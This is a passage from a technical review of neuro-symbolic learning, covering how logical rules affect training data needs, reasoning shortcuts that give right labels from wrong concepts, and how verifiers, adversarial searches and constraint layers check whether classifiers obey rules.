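The second network leaves most of its weights at random values and trains only the last layer, so it has 1,000 adjustable parameters per object type instead of 55,660. Replacing the network improved the score more than adding the rules did. With the second network, the rules added only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The two networks used different training algorithms, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But it shows that rules may help partly by compensating for a network that overfits or represents its inputs poorly, and a developer should try a better network before attributing the gain to logic.

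### Predicting how business processes end

Rules can also make a model much worse. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) predicted the outcomes of business processes from their first few steps. They used one set of records on hospital patients with sepsis, one on traffic fines and two from a yearly process-mining challenge (BPIC). One of their example rules is that patients over 60 who don't receive antibiotics within two hours of surgery develop complications.

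Their method has two stages.

1. The network trains for five passes through the data on a weighted loss, with a weight of 0.8 for the labels and 0.2 for the rules.
2. The software scores each rule on validation data, removes those below a threshold, and trains for another 50 passes with the rest.

The score of a rule is

g = s · e^(−λ·v)

where s is the rule's average truth value, v is the variance of its truth values across cases, and λ is 1 or 2. The table gives F1 scores for an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

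| | Sepsis | BPIC 2012 | BPIC 2017 | Traffic fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 70.6 | 52.4 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Logic Tensor Network, labels only | 69.1 | 53.2 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| All rules, one stage | 18.8 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 46.4 |
| Two stages with pruning | 75.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding all the rules directly lowered the score on every set of records. On sepsis, accuracy fell to 21%, although always predicting the more common of the two outcomes would be right at least half the time. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to vacuous satisfaction, which raised the overall satisfaction level at the expense of the labels. They repeated the experiment with a Transformer, and the one-stage version again did worse than training on labels alone on all four sets.

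With two stages, the networks trained with rules scored 0.4 to 10.3 points higher than the plain networks. De Santis and colleagues changed the weighting and the pruning together, so their ablation can't show how much each contributed. The second stage used no weights in this test, so pruning and the better starting point were enough to prevent a collapse.

The pruning score gives even a rule that never applies the highest possible value of 1, because such a rule is fully true in every case. A rule that the network violates in 40% of cases scores about 0.47 with λ = 1, whether the rule is false or the network is wrong. Pruning therefore protects against rules that conflict with the data, but it may also remove the rules that could teach the network the most.

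The largest gains came on a second test set with extra cases that follow the rules. Such cases made up 4% of the sepsis training data and 32% of the test data. The two-stage LSTM scored 90.0, compared with 73.3 for the plain one. This shows that rules can help when an important pattern is rare in the training data. However, De Santis and colleagues chose the extra cases because both the rules and the labels hold for them, which favours a model trained on those rules.

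None of these tests varies the amount of training data within one set of records. De Santis and colleagues argue that rules help most when data are scarce, but they compare sets of records that also differ in many other ways. They obtained their rules partly by mining event logs. A mined rule can direct training towards a pattern that the network would otherwise miss, but it contains no information beyond the records it came from.

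### Very few labels, and pretrained models

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested whether one label per concept is enough when a model also has rules. They used a version of digit addition that includes only some combinations of digits. A standard Logic Tensor Network recognised 13% of the digits. Training it first on one labelled picture of each digit, along with altered copies of those pictures, raised this to 51%, though results varied widely between runs.

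The paper's own method reached 95% with the same ten labels. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and classifies the picture by how close its list is to those of the labelled examples, so similar pictures tend to get the same digit. All three cases used the same rules but differed in how far the information in each label spread to unlabelled pictures.

More data without concept labels did not always help. On photographs of driving scenes, where the concepts are reasons for actions such as stopping, standard DeepProbLog learned the concepts less well as more of these photographs were added. Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain that photographs without concept labels affect training only through the rules, so adding more of them reduces the influence of the few labelled ones. Training can then settle on a wrong interpretation of the concepts if the rules permit several.

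Using a pretrained model can also reduce the need for labels. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that developers should prompt a large general-purpose model to extract the symbols and leave the reasoning to a program. For digit addition, the model would read the two digits and ordinary code would apply the addition rule, without further training or labelled sums.

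Badreddine and colleagues trained their plain network for digit addition from random parameters, so their result doesn't show how much a rule would help a pretrained model. Donadello and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared their system with a trained object detector, and the rules gave mixed results.

### When a rule should help

A rule can save data only if it adds information that the labels don't already provide. If a network fits every label and all the labels obey the rule, the rule's loss on those examples is zero, and so is its gradient. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why the "exactly one class" rule made no difference with a full set of labels. The sushi rule still helped with full labels because the network trained without it almost never produced a valid ranking.

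The rule must also be true of the data, or nearly so, which is hardest to check when labels are scarce. A developer with thousands of labels can measure how often the labelled examples break the rule, and the data loss strongly counteracts a false rule during training. When there are only ten labels, the rule has much more influence on the network, and there may be no labelled exception to reveal the mistake. A bad rule can therefore do the most damage in the same setting where rules could reduce the need for labels the most.

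Finally, the developer has to include unlabelled examples in the rule's variables. Applying "exactly one class" only to the 100 labelled digits would have added almost nothing, since each label already identifies the class. The gain came from the other 50,000 pictures, which had no labels. The rule also needs a useful gradient on the unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of their rule, but one had a truth value of 1 for every output and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither provided a useful gradient.

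A rule can meet all these conditions and still fail. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a task in which the training data contain no labels for the digit 6. Instead, the network has a rule that a picture shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The rule is mostly true, supplies the missing information and applies to every unlabelled picture. But the network can also satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9, in which case the rule gives it no gradient towards recognising a 6.

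## Whether learned concepts mean what the rules assume

If a network satisfies the rule about sixes without recognising any sixes, its output named "6" doesn't detect sixes. This is a problem for explainability, the second of the three promises, which depends on the names being right. If a driving system stops the car, a person should be able to explain why by seeing that its "red light" output is high and finding the rule "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop". Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe a common belief that complying with the rules makes the learned concepts easier for people to understand. These concepts are the intermediate predictions, such as digits or traffic lights, from which the rules derive a final label.

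A programmer names an output "red light" before training, when the output is still random. Training then adjusts the output until the final labels are correct. Unless somebody has labelled the actual red lights, the loss doesn't compare the output with them, so the output may not detect red lights.

### Wrong digits, right sums

Suppose a network has to learn digits from sums, and its training data contain only pictures of 2 + 3 labelled 5 and pictures of 2 + 4 labelled 6. Reading every digit correctly fits these labels, but so does reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. More generally, the network can read 2 as a digit a if it also reads 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a. All three must be digits, so a can be anything from 0 to 5, which gives six readings that fit the data, five of them wrong. New pictures of the same pairs wouldn't expose the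 mistake, but a picture of 3 + 4 would, because the wrong reading above gives 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 7.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that achieves the best possible score on the training labels but differs from the true concepts. Longer training doesn't help, because the loss is already as low as it can be.

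Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Since both mean "stop", the network can use its "red light" output for pedestrians and its "pedestrian" output for red lights, and still stop at the right times. Its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be "red light". The mistake becomes dangerous if a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

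In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case from reinforcement learning, in which an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. Swapping the names of the two objects did not affect its rewards but could cause failures in a new task that treats them differently. They also note that shortcuts are harmless if a developer only needs correct labels that comply with the rules.

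### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network outputs for it, and β the function that derives a label from concepts using the rules. A reading α fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that pass this test, minus one for the correct reading, α(g) = g.

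The two concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" give four combinations. Only "neither" means "go", so the network must identify it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", and the network can map each of them to any of the three. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts, and another predicts a red light whenever either is present. In general, M combinations with the same label contribute a factor of M^M.

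These 27 readings give the right label for every possible combination, so extra photographs cannot rule any of them out. More data helps only if it includes new combinations. In the digit example, adding the sum 2 + 2 = 4 would rule out every reading except the correct one.

Whether correct labels require correct concepts depends on the rules. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for deriving a label from two yes-or-no concepts, A and B. If the label is 2A + B, each of the four combinations has its own label, so a network must get the concepts right to get every label right. If the label is "A or B", three combinations share a label, so a network can take a shortcut, predicting the correct label from the wrong concepts.

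The design of the network can matter even more. Suppose the training data contain all 100 pairs of digits with their sums, and one network takes both pictures as input together. It can label any pair as any other pair with the same sum, so nearly 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways of labeling the 100 pairs fit the data. If the network instead applies one classifier to each picture separately, only the correct labeling fits.

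Marconato and colleagues tested this by training each system repeatedly until 30 runs scored nearly perfectly on the labels. When one network read both pictures together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the semantic-loss runs and all the Logic Tensor Network runs had learned a shortcut. When the pictures were read separately, none had. On a task where the label was the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd), separate reading reduced the share of runs with shortcuts from 100% to 0% for all three systems.

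Reading each picture separately doesn't always ensure that the network learns the right concepts. In the task with two pictures of 0 or 1 and the label "different" or "not different", a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still predict every label correctly. If the label is instead the parity of three bits, the same swap changes the parity, so the network would predict the wrong labels.

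A theorem by Wang and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues include in their survey, explains why addition is a favourable case. Suppose a classifier misreads a fraction q of threes as fives. Then it reads a fraction q² of the pairs of threes as 5 + 5 and gives the sum as 10 instead of 6. Each digit gives a different sum when added to itself, so a low error on the sums forces q to be low. The guarantee is fairly weak, because an error of 1% on pairs of equal digits still allows q to be 10%. It also requires the data to contain such pairs, which is why two sums without a repeated digit were not enough.

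### Symmetries in the rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to how the network reads its inputs that leave every rule satisfied. In one example, the digits are 0 to 3 and the only sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The network can swap the digits within either sum and exchange the two pairs, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Telling the network which picture shows a 1 also settles the 2, so only the order of 0 and 3 remains open. That leaves two readings, although the paper gives the number as four.

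The two sums in this example have no digit in common, so neither constrains the other. Linking all the digits through shared sums often helps but isn't always enough. Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of rules can exclude every swap of two values and still allow a rotation of three or more. For example, suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2 and the label is the difference between two of them modulo 3. Adding one to every digit, with 2 becoming 0, leaves all the differences unchanged.

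A developer can check for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends only on the rules and on which combinations the data contain. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to determine whether any wrong reading fits, and countrss, a tool described in the survey, estimates how many do. Both problems are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.

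By default, the solver's check considers only readings in which every concept has a distinct value, so it misses the reading that turns both 2 and 4 into 3. Takemura and colleagues' program can also search for readings that merge concepts, and this option is worth using because trained networks merge concepts very often.

### Satisfying a rule without learning the concept

In a reasoning shortcut, the network predicts the labels using concepts to which it has given the wrong meanings. It can also satisfy a rule vacuously, by making the "if" half false, and never learn the concept in the "then" half. Takemura and Inoue measured this in their task without labelled sixes, where only the rule about upside-down pictures could teach the network to recognise a 6.

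| System | All digits correct | Upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The plain network classified 67% of the upside-down sixes as nines, so the rule applied to most of them and could have taught the network to recognise sixes. In Logic Tensor Networks, the network instead learned to classify almost none of them as nines. Training with the rule also damaged the rest of the classifier, and overall accuracy was 28 points lower than without the rule.

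DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog that uses probabilistic grammars, learned the concept properly. It satisfies the rule for at least 97.7% of the sixes because it recognises them. Logic Tensor Networks satisfy it for at least 99.6%, but almost always because the "if" half is false. A developer who looked only at how often the rule holds would therefore choose Logic Tensor Networks over the system that learned the concept.

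Takemura and Inoue's own method encodes the rules as a matrix, with one entry for each statement about a picture. They argue that this forces the network to commit to definite classifications. But NeurASP, which also links each output to a single logical statement, recognised no sixes. Neither did the method from *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, although it was designed to prevent this failure. The successful systems did poorly when the missing digit was 9 and the pictures came from USPS, a smaller collection of handwritten digits. DeepStochLog recognised 10.7% of the nines and the matrix method 19.4%.

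### Right labels, wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues measured how far label and concept scores can diverge on a restricted version of digit addition called MNIST-EvenOdd. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the training data contain 16, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. A classifier can therefore exchange even and odd digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both 12. The same classifier read each picture separately. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

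| System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so networks scoring this close to zero were systematically wrong. Andolfi and Giunchiglia later ran the same task from rsbench, a 2024 benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts, and measured collapse, the share of concept values that a network never uses. Collapse was 0.79 for Logic Tensor Networks and about 0.67 for DeepProbLog, so the networks used only two or three of the ten digits. In one of their examples, a network reads both 0 and 6 as 3 and both 2 and 8 as 5, so it still gets the correct sums for 0 + 6 and 2 + 8.

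The gap also appears on real photographs. In BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes, the system uses 21 yes-or-no concepts to decide whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Marconato and colleagues' DeepProbLog model scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. A model whose concepts they trained directly on labels scored 64.8 and 60.3, so choosing between the two by action score would favor the model that predicts the concepts less well.

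Takemura and Inoue tested whether adding sums corrects the learned concepts. They used only the digits 0 to 4 and started with the two ambiguous sums from the digit example, plus 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. Three readings of the digits fit these four sums. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. The last column also includes 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The figures are the share of digits each system recognised.

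| System | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test pictures, so NeurASP and the matrix method seem to have learned those two digits and used a shortcut for the other three until the extra sums ruled it out. A network that recognised only zeros would score 19.1%, their share of the test pictures.

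Logic Tensor Networks stayed at that level even when only one reading fitted the data. Counting the shortcuts shows which solutions are possible, but it can't show that training will find the right one. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is harder to interpret. Any reading that fits the sums must get the zeros right, so this network must have failed in some way other than learning a shortcut. DeepProbLog learns ordinary digit addition well, so the set-up of this test may have caused the failure.

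### Remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd

Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies for shortcuts, separately and together.

- Concept labels give the network the right answer for some concepts. Here they covered the digits 4 and 9.
- Reconstruction adds a second network that has to redraw the picture from the predicted concept and a description of the handwriting style. If the first network reads both 2 and 4 as 3, the second shouldn't be able to tell which one to draw.
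- An entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often over the whole data set. It differs from the entropy penalty in semi-supervised learning, which makes each single prediction more confident.

The table gives the F1 scores for concepts. The last row is from Andolfi and Giunchiglia, who repeated most of the other tests with similar results. Their prototype method classifies a picture by its similarity to labelled examples.

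| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Prototypes, one label per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Only the prototypes were sufficient by themselves. The labels for 4 and 9 should give a score of about 20 even if the network learns nothing else, as they did with the semantic loss. The other two systems apparently didn't learn from them, possibly because Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on the sums, which doesn't reward a network for matching the concept labels.

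Reconstruction did not stop networks from merging digits in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's test, where collapse stayed at 0.70 for all three systems. In theory it should have, but the theory assumes that the description of style contains no information about which digit is shown. A real network can store the digit in that description and redraw the picture correctly while its concept output remains wrong. Even when reconstruction works, it can't detect a one-to-one swap, because the network that redraws the picture can learn to draw a 2 whenever the concept is "3".

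### Remedies on harder tasks

Prototypes did worse outside digit addition. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with one labelled picture per concept scored 94 on the concepts, compared with 25 without labels. Ordinary pretraining on the same labelled pictures and altered copies of them reached 91, so most of this gain came from the labels. The score fell to 65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 42 when two had none.

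For the driving scenes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 photographs. Prototypes raised the concept score from 8 to 16, but the score varied by about 15 points between runs. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The baseline of 8 is much lower than the 39.4 that Marconato and colleagues report, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

When Marconato and colleagues used concept labels throughout the driving data, the concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The concepts for turning left remained poor because many of their human annotations were wrong. Pretrained vision-language models could supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which such models misidentified some basic visual concepts.

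Training on several tasks at once can replace concept labels, because a wrong interpretation of the concepts then has to fit every task. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on three pairs of digits. The systems' concept scores were close to zero after training on sums alone and between 38 and 78 after training on products alone. After training on both, every system scored at least 98.

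The tasks have to separate the right concepts, though. For the sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, also giving the products 6 and 8 leaves only the correct reading, because 2 is the only digit that can occur in both pairs. The survey wrongly makes the same claim for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), where swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product.

A developer can also add a rule, such as that red and green lights are never on together. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. This requires no extra labels, but an expert must find a true rule that separates the confused concepts. Digit addition has no such rule to add, because the existing rule already defines addition completely.

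### Models that report their own ambiguity

If the data allow several readings, a network can at least avoid being confident in one of them. BEARS does this by training several networks and rewarding them for finding different readings. In the driving example, one network may report every pedestrian as a red light, while another reports every red light as a pedestrian. Because they still agree on green lights, the average of their outputs is uncertain about "red light" and "pedestrian" but confident about "green light", and the decision to stop remains correct.

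According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 networks are enough for BEARS in practice. NeSyDM achieves a similar effect with a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of BEARS does. Neither method assumes that concepts are independent.

Both systems' uncertainty shows which concepts need labels, though neither system corrects the concepts itself. If a person labels the most uncertain concepts first, the network needs fewer labels in total. Using an ordinary DeepProbLog model's uncertainty to choose what to label works less well, because the model is often confident about wrong concepts.

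### Which explanations survive

An explanation such as "the car stopped because there was a red light" makes one claim about the system's computation and another about the street. In DeepProbLog, the first is correct because the system uses the rules to derive the action from its concepts. A person can follow each step and see which output led to the decision. The claim about the street is correct only if that output detects red lights.

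When developers use rules only in the loss and discard them after training, the concepts a network predicts may play no part in how it chooses a label. In Marconato and colleagues' version of the semantic loss, for example, a separate layer predicts the labels without applying the rules, so the concepts and the label are two predictions from the same network.

Testing whether a network's outputs match their names takes much less work than training on concept labels. The Logic Tensor Network that recognised 13% of the digits would misclassify about nine out of ten labelled pictures, so a handful is enough to reveal the problem. Rare combinations need a larger test, and a developer should include combinations that were missing from the training data. If the test shows a consistent one-to-one swap, renaming the outputs repairs the explanations. Renaming can't repair a network that classifies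 both 0 and 6 as 3, because its output is the same for both digits.

Without concept labels, the data can support an explanation only as far as the rules and final labels distinguish the concepts. For the car, the most specific explanation the data supports is "there was a red light or a pedestrian", which is less specific than the named outputs suggest but correct under every reading that fits the data.

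## Whether trained models obey the rules

The third promised benefit is control over a model's behavior. Training on a rule only lowers a loss, so a developer must still check whether the trained network follows the rule. Researchers measure this in three ways, and the same network can score above 90% on one and below 5% on another.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is satisfaction on test data, which the developer finds by running the network on new inputs and counting how many outputs obey the rule. If the rule is about small changes to a picture, the developer can add random changes to each test picture and count again. The result estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation.

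A harder test is to search for violations of the rule. For each test picture, software follows the gradient to look for a small change to the picture that makes the network break the rule, as some systems also do during training. The score is the share of pictures for which the search finds no such change. Researchers call this search an attack because someone could use it to fool the network.

Verified satisfaction is the strictest of the three. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the rule holds for every input in a region, such as every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Many verifiers work on networks made of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the verifier has fixed which units return 0, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region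 breaks a simple rule. Each unit has two states, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. A verifier can rule out many cases at once, but large networks still take too long to verify.

If the verifier proves that the rule holds throughout the region around a picture, no attack within that region can succeed, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the rule holds there.

### Why a low loss is not enough

Training computes the loss only on the inputs it uses, so a network with a low loss can still break the rule on other inputs. A low average can also hide violations among the inputs used. An average loss of 0.001 over 1,000 inputs could come from a tiny violation on every input, or from a complete violation on one and none on the rest.

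A small difference in loss can also separate a network that obeys a rule from one that doesn't. Capucci and colleagues use the rule that a network's output may change by at most δ when its input changes slightly. If one network's output changes by just under δ and another's by just over δ, the two behave almost identically, but only the first obeys the rule. Capucci and colleagues conclude that verification should become a matter of degree. That is reasonable when δ is arbitrary, but less so when it marks a physical limit, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft.

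### Attacks and proofs on dice

Flinkow and colleagues compared their logic, QLL, with older logics on all three measures. They used small image classifiers with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels, because larger networks would have been too slow to verify. They used the same training settings for every logic, without tuning them individually, and averaged each result over five runs. They ran the verifier, Marabou, on a random sample of test images with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The tables list cases it could neither prove nor disprove in that time as "unresolved".

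One of the data sets has 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Two opposite faces never appear together, so the network must report exactly one face from each opposite pair. This rule has to hold for every change to the image of up to 4/255 per pixel. The figures are percentages, and those after ± are standard deviations between runs. STL is Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic.

| Logic | Accuracy | Obeys under random changes | Resists attack using its own logic | Resists attack using QLL | Verified | Unresolved |
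|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 83.8 | 90.6 | – | 25.6 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Product | 84.2 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 30.9 | 3.4 ± 3.4 | 10.3 |
| DL2 | 83.7 | 93.8 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 |
| STL | 82.9 | 97.4 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 4.4 |
| QLL | 82.5 | 95.9 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 |

The networks trained with product fuzzy logic resisted attack in 92.2% of cases, but the verifier proved the rule in only 3.4%. It showed that a violation exists in 86% of cases and timed out in the remaining 10.3%, so timeouts explain little of the gap.

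The attack missed these violations because it also used product logic, whose gradient, like DL2's, vanishes once a rule holds. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with a QLL loss, the rule held in only 30.9% of cases. A developer who tests a network with the same logic that trained it may therefore greatly overestimate how often it obeys the rule. Tests with random changes are even less informative, since every version scored above 90%, including the one trained without the rule.

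QLL has the highest verified share, but it is still low at 14.7%, or about ten of the 68 pictures in the test set. The networks trained without the rule reached 6.2%, more than those trained with DL2 or product logic, so there is no sign that either of these older logics helped with this rule. The evidence that QLL helped is weak because the runs varied so much. Halving the permitted change raised the verified share to 42.4% for QLL and 27.6% for the networks trained without the rule.

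### Digits and clothing

The results on handwritten digits are clearer. The rule requires the correct digit to keep the highest score under every change of up to 0.2 per pixel.

| Logic | Accuracy | Resists attack using its own logic | Resists attack using QLL | Verified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
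| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

The other fuzzy logics also had a verified share of 0%. DL2's average of 10.4% comes almost entirely from one of its five runs, because a standard deviation of 21.6 is close to the largest possible for that average. QLL's results also varied widely, and its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than without the rule.

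The verified share is a lower limit on how often the rule holds, because some cases were unresolved, and successful attacks set an upper limit. If the verifier's sample is representative, the rule holds for between 46% and 68% of pictures with QLL, and for between 10% and 23% with DL2. These ranges don't overlap, so the 30-second limit alone doesn't explain QLL's lead. When the permitted change was halved, QLL's verified share was 88.2%.

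For pictures of clothing, Flinkow and colleagues added a rule that the correct label for a garment must score higher than every type of footwear, and the correct label for footwear must score higher than every type of garment. QLL's verified share on this rule is 97.4% in the paper's introduction but 87.2% in its main table. The appendix shows that the two figures come from different values of QLL's hardness p.

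| Logic | Accuracy | Verified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.4 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| QLL, p = 2 | 84.9 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 |

QLL's figure is the best of four settings, which favors it slightly but doesn't change the ranking. DL2 would reach only 67.6% even if the rule held in all of its unresolved cases. STL, which also had four settings, reached at most 28.4%. The softest version of QLL did best although it is the furthest from ordinary logic, and it also had the lowest accuracy.

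QLL did not beat every competing logic on every rule, although the paper claims it did. On a weaker dice rule, which only forbids reporting two opposite faces, the best verified shares were 82.9% for QLL and 82.4% for STL. On a rule that keeps the correct label's score above a fixed threshold, QLL and STL had identical results, because that formula contains no "and" or "or" for them to treat differently.

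The networks without a rule are also an imperfect baseline because they were trained without the worst-case search. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the logic from that of training on altered pictures. A network trained on such pictures with the ordinary loss would be a better control. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative because of the size of the networks and data sets and the simplicity of the rules.

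### Training, verifying and retraining

Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, observe that networks rarely satisfy a rule by default, so it makes sense to train on the rule before trying to verify it. Repeating the two steps is called continuous verification:

1. Write the rule as a formal specification.
2. Translate the specification into a loss and train the network.
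3. Give the same specification to a verifier.
4. If the verifier can't prove the rule, retrain the network and verify it again.

A developer who translates a rule by hand, once for the loss and again for the verifier, may train on one rule and check a different one. Affeldt and colleagues warn that translating rules into a training objective by hand can cause major discrepancies. They describe Vehicle, a language in which the developer writes the specification once and a compiler produces both the loss and the input for the verifier.

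The loss uses a version of the rule with smooth connectives and a graded value, while the verifier uses one that is either true or false. A network can therefore reach a low loss and still fail verification, and another round of training is not guaranteed to fix this. If the verifier times out, the developer doesn't know whether the network needs more training or the verifier needs more time.

Retraining changes a network's parameters, so earlier proofs no longer apply and verification has to start again. In Flinkow and colleagues' experiments, training took about 89 hours of computing time and verification about 211, even though the networks were tiny.

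The proofs also cover only inputs close to sampled pictures whose correct labels were known. A verified share of 46% means that the verifier proved the rule around 46% of those pictures. The proofs don't cover a picture that a user supplies later. This limitation doesn't apply when the rule itself specifies the range of inputs to check. For example, engineers can state which decisions an aircraft's collision-avoidance network must never make for a given range of sensor readings, and a verifier can check the whole range.

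### Layers that enforce rules

Some rules don't need a verifier, because the network's design can make violations impossible. For the dice rule, a final step could compare the two scores in each pair of opposite faces and report the face with the higher score. With these three comparisons, the network would obey the rule on every possible picture, whereas training with QLL achieved a verified share of 14.7%.

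Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, do this for any rule in propositional logic. Their layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination of outputs to 0 and rescales the rest:

P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x)

Here q is the distribution the network produces for input x, and c(y) is 1 if the combination y obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Z(x) is the total probability q gives to the permitted combinations. In the earlier example with the rule "exactly one of A, B and C is true", the permitted combinations had probabilities of 0.28, 0.12 and 0.07, so Z was 0.47. Dividing by 0.47 gives about 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15, and the other five combinations get exactly 0. After training, the layer returns the most probable permitted combination.

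The semantic loss uses the same total, since it equals −log Z(x). But the layer's training loss for a labelled example is

−log P(y | x) = −log q(y | x) + log Z(x)

so log Z(x) has the opposite sign. The semantic loss pushes the network to give more probability to the permitted combinations as a group. With the layer, training only has to raise the correct combination relative to the other permitted ones, and the network underneath can go on giving most of its probability to forbidden ones. A developer therefore has to keep the layer after training.

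Both q and c are arithmetic circuits, and q can represent dependence between outputs. Computing Z takes time proportional to the size of the combined circuit. Ahmed and colleagues list six requirements for such methods, including consistency, generality and efficiency, and find that only their own layer meets all six. But their definition of efficiency is generous, because a circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula.

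Another approach, *CCN+* by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, adjusts the outputs one at a time. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), the developer first puts the outputs in a fixed order. The software then rewrites each rule as an if-then statement whose conclusion comes later in that order than its conditions, and corrects each output to fit the rules that apply to it.

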